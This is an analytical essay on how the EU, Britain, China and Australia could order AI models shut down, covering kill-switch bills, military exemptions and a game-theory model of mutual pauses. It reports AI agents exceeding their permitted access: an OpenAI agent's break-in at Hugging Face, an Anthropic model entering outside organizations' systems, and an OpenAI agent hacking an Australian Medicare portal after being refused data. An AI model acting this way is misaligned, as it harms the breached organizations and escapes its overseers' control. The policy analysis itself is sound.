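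The Commission has moved slowly so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a spokesman warned that it could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where in the EU they had caused trouble (summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Advocacy groups and two members of the European Parliament want it to remove models from the market if necessary. They also point out that the strictest duties depend on what labs declare about themselves.

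It is unclear whether the act covers the incidents that prompted these questions, which include OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In another incident, an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organizations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told the press that this exemption covers the labs' testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats the investigation as a test of whether the act applies.

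The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But that phrase normally refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission has a stronger case on GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release the day the attack began, than on the prototype, which OpenAI never meant to sell.

### The military exclusion

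The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever runs them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the act's own explanation, adds that international law already governs military activity.

The exclusion mentions systems but not models, which matters when a lab sells the same model to hospitals and to an army. The Commission could ask the lab to recall the model from civilian customers, but the army's system would still fall outside the act, so the army could keep running the model if it had its own copy. France is building this kind of arrangement with Mistral, the best-known European lab. The French armed forces can run Mistral's models on French infrastructure under an agreement announced in January 2026, and only the French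 government could order those copies shut down.

Some uses are harder to classify than a hospital's or an army's, such as a police unit using a model to look for terrorists. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, predicts that national security will be difficult to separate from ordinary public security. During an emergency, a ministry that wanted to keep its model could use that uncertainty to delay a shutdown.

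### Britain's unfinished powers

The British government has good access to the labs but little power over them. It signed voluntary memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, followed by one with Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The labs let the government's AI Security Institute test frontier models, often before release. The institute can warn a lab about a model but cannot block its release.

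In October 2026, the institute was evaluating the latest models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials were also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers they should not release a system if they could not control its risks.

Parliament has meanwhile been debating a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP *Alex Sobel's amendment* would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data center, or an AI system in one, during an AI emergency. Its supporters are concerned about catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Members of the House of Lords made a similar call for emergency powers, Kelly (2026)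 reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

The government publicly opposed the idea in September. A spokesperson told the BBC that cutting off British users would not stop people in other countries from developing or misusing the models, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is true, and it is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a British switch could stop dangerous AI everywhere, but it is a poor objection to the amendment. If an agent in a data center near London were attacking British hospitals, the minister would want to stop it, whatever other countries were developing.

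The UK government has also proposed a power close to a shutdown order. Its August amendments would let ministers order companies in critical sectors, including data centers, to restrict, disable or remove a supplier's technology on national security grounds, possibly in secret (Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers designed the power with suppliers like Huawei in mind, but it could also apply to AI labs, since they are suppliers too. In early September, ministers were considering a further power to restrict access to dangerous AI systems, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

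On October 19 the British government added a bill amendment to help it learn how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the government would get broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If an American lab refused, Britain would have to decide whether to punish a company whose products its own agencies use. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, and Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, expected a major vote on November 24.

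### China's control over its labs

Chinese officials have the broadest powers. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its model before offering certain generative AI services to the public. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and have foreign services blocked.

Chinese authorities have shown that they can act quickly against a large technology company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, China's internet regulator ordered app stores in the country to remove its app. The app did not return until January 2023. The order did not shut down the service, since people who already had the app could keep using it.

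China also sets strict reporting deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four. The proposed American Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days. China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents. But the government has not publicly ordered a lab to stop a running frontier model, so outsiders cannot tell how well these measures would work. Strict deadlines do not guarantee honest reports. Local officials in Wuhan played down the first Covid-19 cases even though China had built a national disease-reporting system after SARS.

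The Chinese military also buys systems built on AI labs' models, though less visibly than the Pentagon does. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's models, and the military has requested systems built on them in procurement notices. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, an order to the company would not stop the military's copies, but an order from the Central Military Commission should. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and also leads the Communist Party, and no Western leader has comparable authority over both the army and the labs.

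### Australia and the Medicare portal

Countries that only use foreign models have the least control. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

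OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, the team emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the email nine days after it arrived.

The news took 92 days to reach the people who might have ordered a response. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. The last nine passed inside the Australian government. A law requiring faster disclosure could have removed the 29 days. Australia could have avoided most of the nine on its own with a contact point staffed around the clock.

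OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Albanese raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman, and that three other government systems may also have been affected.

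An earlier warning would have let Australia close the portal, but not stop the agent. Since 2021, Australian law has given ministers last-resort powers over critical infrastructure during a serious cyberattack, and these can extend to data centers. But the powers apply to infrastructure in Australia, and OpenAI's agent presumably ran in the United States. A country in this position can also ban an AI product, though a ban on its use there would not prevent the model from breaking into the country's government systems. Italy's privacy regulator imposed such a ban in 2023, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks.

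| Government | Models on its market | Foreign labs' internal tests | Its own military's copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Probably exempt before release | Left to member states |
| United Kingdom | No general AI shutdown power in force; several proposals | Voluntary access; inspection powers proposed | Under its own command |
| China | Can suspend domestic services and block foreign ones | None | Under the Central Military Commission |
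| Australia | Can restrict use at home; AI safety law planned for 2027 | None | Under its own command |

The last column applies only if the armed forces run the model themselves. If they use a service hosted in the United States, they can stop using it, but somebody else has to shut it down.

### What a lab's Pentagon work means for an ally's request

Suppose Australia asked OpenAI to shut down a model that was attacking its hospitals while American forces were using the same model in a war. OpenAI could take down the copies involved in the attack and leave the Pentagon's running, so the two governments' interests might not conflict. But if the model had a fault that called for withdrawing every copy, OpenAI would have to choose between a foreign government's request and its largest military customer, and Washington could pressure it with the same threats it had used against Anthropic.

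American officials might also know more about the fault than they would share, especially if US intelligence agencies were exploiting the same ability. Australia relies on the United States for intelligence and nuclear submarines, so its ministers might hesitate to press them.

The Pentagon connection could help Australia get warnings, though. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, works closely with the American National Security Agency. If labs reported incidents to the NSA, a warning could reach a duty officer in Canberra within hours. That did not happen in the Medicare case, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's defense work sped up or delayed its email. Indonesia or Brazil would have the same difficulty with a lab that favored the Pentagon, but they lack the intelligence ties that might make up for it.

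### Why two rivals might both continue

Britain's objection to a kill switch is a mild version of American officials' argument about China, that stopping is useless or dangerous while a rival continues. A simple model shows when that argument is right. Two countries, A and B, each run a powerful but risky AI program and must decide whether to stop. If only one continues, it gains an advantage worth 4 points and the other loses 4. If both continue, neither gains an advantage. Each program that continues also might cause a disaster, which adds an expected loss of 3 points for each country. In each cell, A's result comes first.

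| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| **A continues** | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

If B stops, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If B continues, A gets −6 by continuing and −7 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both continue and get −6, although each would get 0 if both stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither country is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

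The result depends on who suffers from a disaster. If the expected damage from each program still totals 6 points but falls entirely on the country running it, A gets 4 − 6 = −2 by continuing alone, which is worse than the 0 from stopping. If B continues, A gets −4 by stopping and −6 by continuing. A should therefore stop whatever B does. This case covers an agent that is damaging its own army's networks or a model that gives its own commanders bad advice. Leaving such a system on because China has not turned off its own would be a mistake.

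Verification changes the original game in a different way. Suppose both countries agree to stop, and each will restart if it catches the other cheating. A country that cheats gets 1 if nobody notices and −6 if it is caught and the race resumes. If the probability of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 − 6*p*, or 1 − 7*p*, on average. That is less than zero once *p* is above one in seven, so inspectors could miss most cheating and still deter it.

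Inspections would have to be much better if one country thought the danger was small. If B believed that each program reduced each country's payoff by only 1 point, it would expect 3 points from cheating undetected and −2 from a resumed race. Deterring it would then require at least a 60 percent chance of being caught. This is a serious problem because leaders who play down the danger are also likely to resist intrusive inspections. Agreement about the evidence may therefore help sustain a pause as much as better monitoring would.

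The model treats stopping as one decision, and its 4-point advantage makes sense for a pause lasting months. A two-day shutdown of one faulty AI system gives a rival very little, except perhaps in the middle of a battle, so rivalry is a much stronger argument against a long pause in training than against an emergency shutdown. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's AI models supports this, since Washington acted without waiting for China to act. The model also leaves out companies, elections and third countries. It can't be used to determine the real payoffs, but it helps identify the facts that someone who says "China won't stop" would have to establish.

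### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have committed to little. They held an AI dialogue around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's statement that the technology must develop under human control.

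After the visit, each government published its own account, and the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match almost word for word. The United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November, and agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) also reports the November date in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

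Those passages don't define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one, or commit either country to stopping anything. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argue that the governments need a habit of talking before a crisis.

A channel would still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. But the other government may not answer. China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A message that a model has been switched off also doesn't prove that it has, so a mutual pause would need some other means of verification.

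Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments affirmed in their written accounts of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

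Even if put in writing, Bessent's version would not amount to a halt, because a person could still approve every strike that a faulty model recommends. European officials are pressing for a broader, global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN but have not yet persuaded Trump, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

### Whether military AI makes a mutual halt harder

Military use intensifies the race by making an advantage more valuable. Suppose that in the model, continuing alone becomes worth 6 points instead of 4 because the AI now helps to win wars. Undetected cheating then gains a country 3 points, and the chance of getting caught must exceed one in three to deter it, up from one in seven. Secrecy also makes cheating harder to detect. Neither country would readily let the other's inspectors into a classified data center, and each would have to assume that the programs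 it could not see were still running. The nuclear test moratorium had no inspectors and ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the Soviet biological weapons program grew in secret despite a treaty that banned it.

The opposing argument is that armed forces are good at stopping when ordered to. Two presidents who agreed on a halt could order their militaries to carry it out that day, whereas a halt across dozens of private companies would need new laws in the United States, and probably lawsuits. Armed forces also have experience with inspections. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian officers visited each other's bases and counted the warheads on missiles, which were among the most closely guarded things either country had. The pandemic interrupted these visits in 2020.

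The United States and China have never had an inspection system like that for their nuclear forces, and a copied file of weights is much easier to hide than a missile. The large chip clusters needed for frontier training are easier to find than copied weights, so inspectors could verify a pause in training more easily than a promise to stop using a finished model.

Military integration therefore probably makes it easier for a country to shut down its own faulty system, which depends on people obeying orders. It probably also makes a long mutual pause harder, because each country must be able to check that its rival has stopped. Negotiators could try to avoid this problem by pausing only civilian training and exempting classified work. Each side would then wonder whether the other had moved its best researchers and chips to a military site, and this suspicion would be more plausible the closer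 the other side's labs already were to the armed forces.
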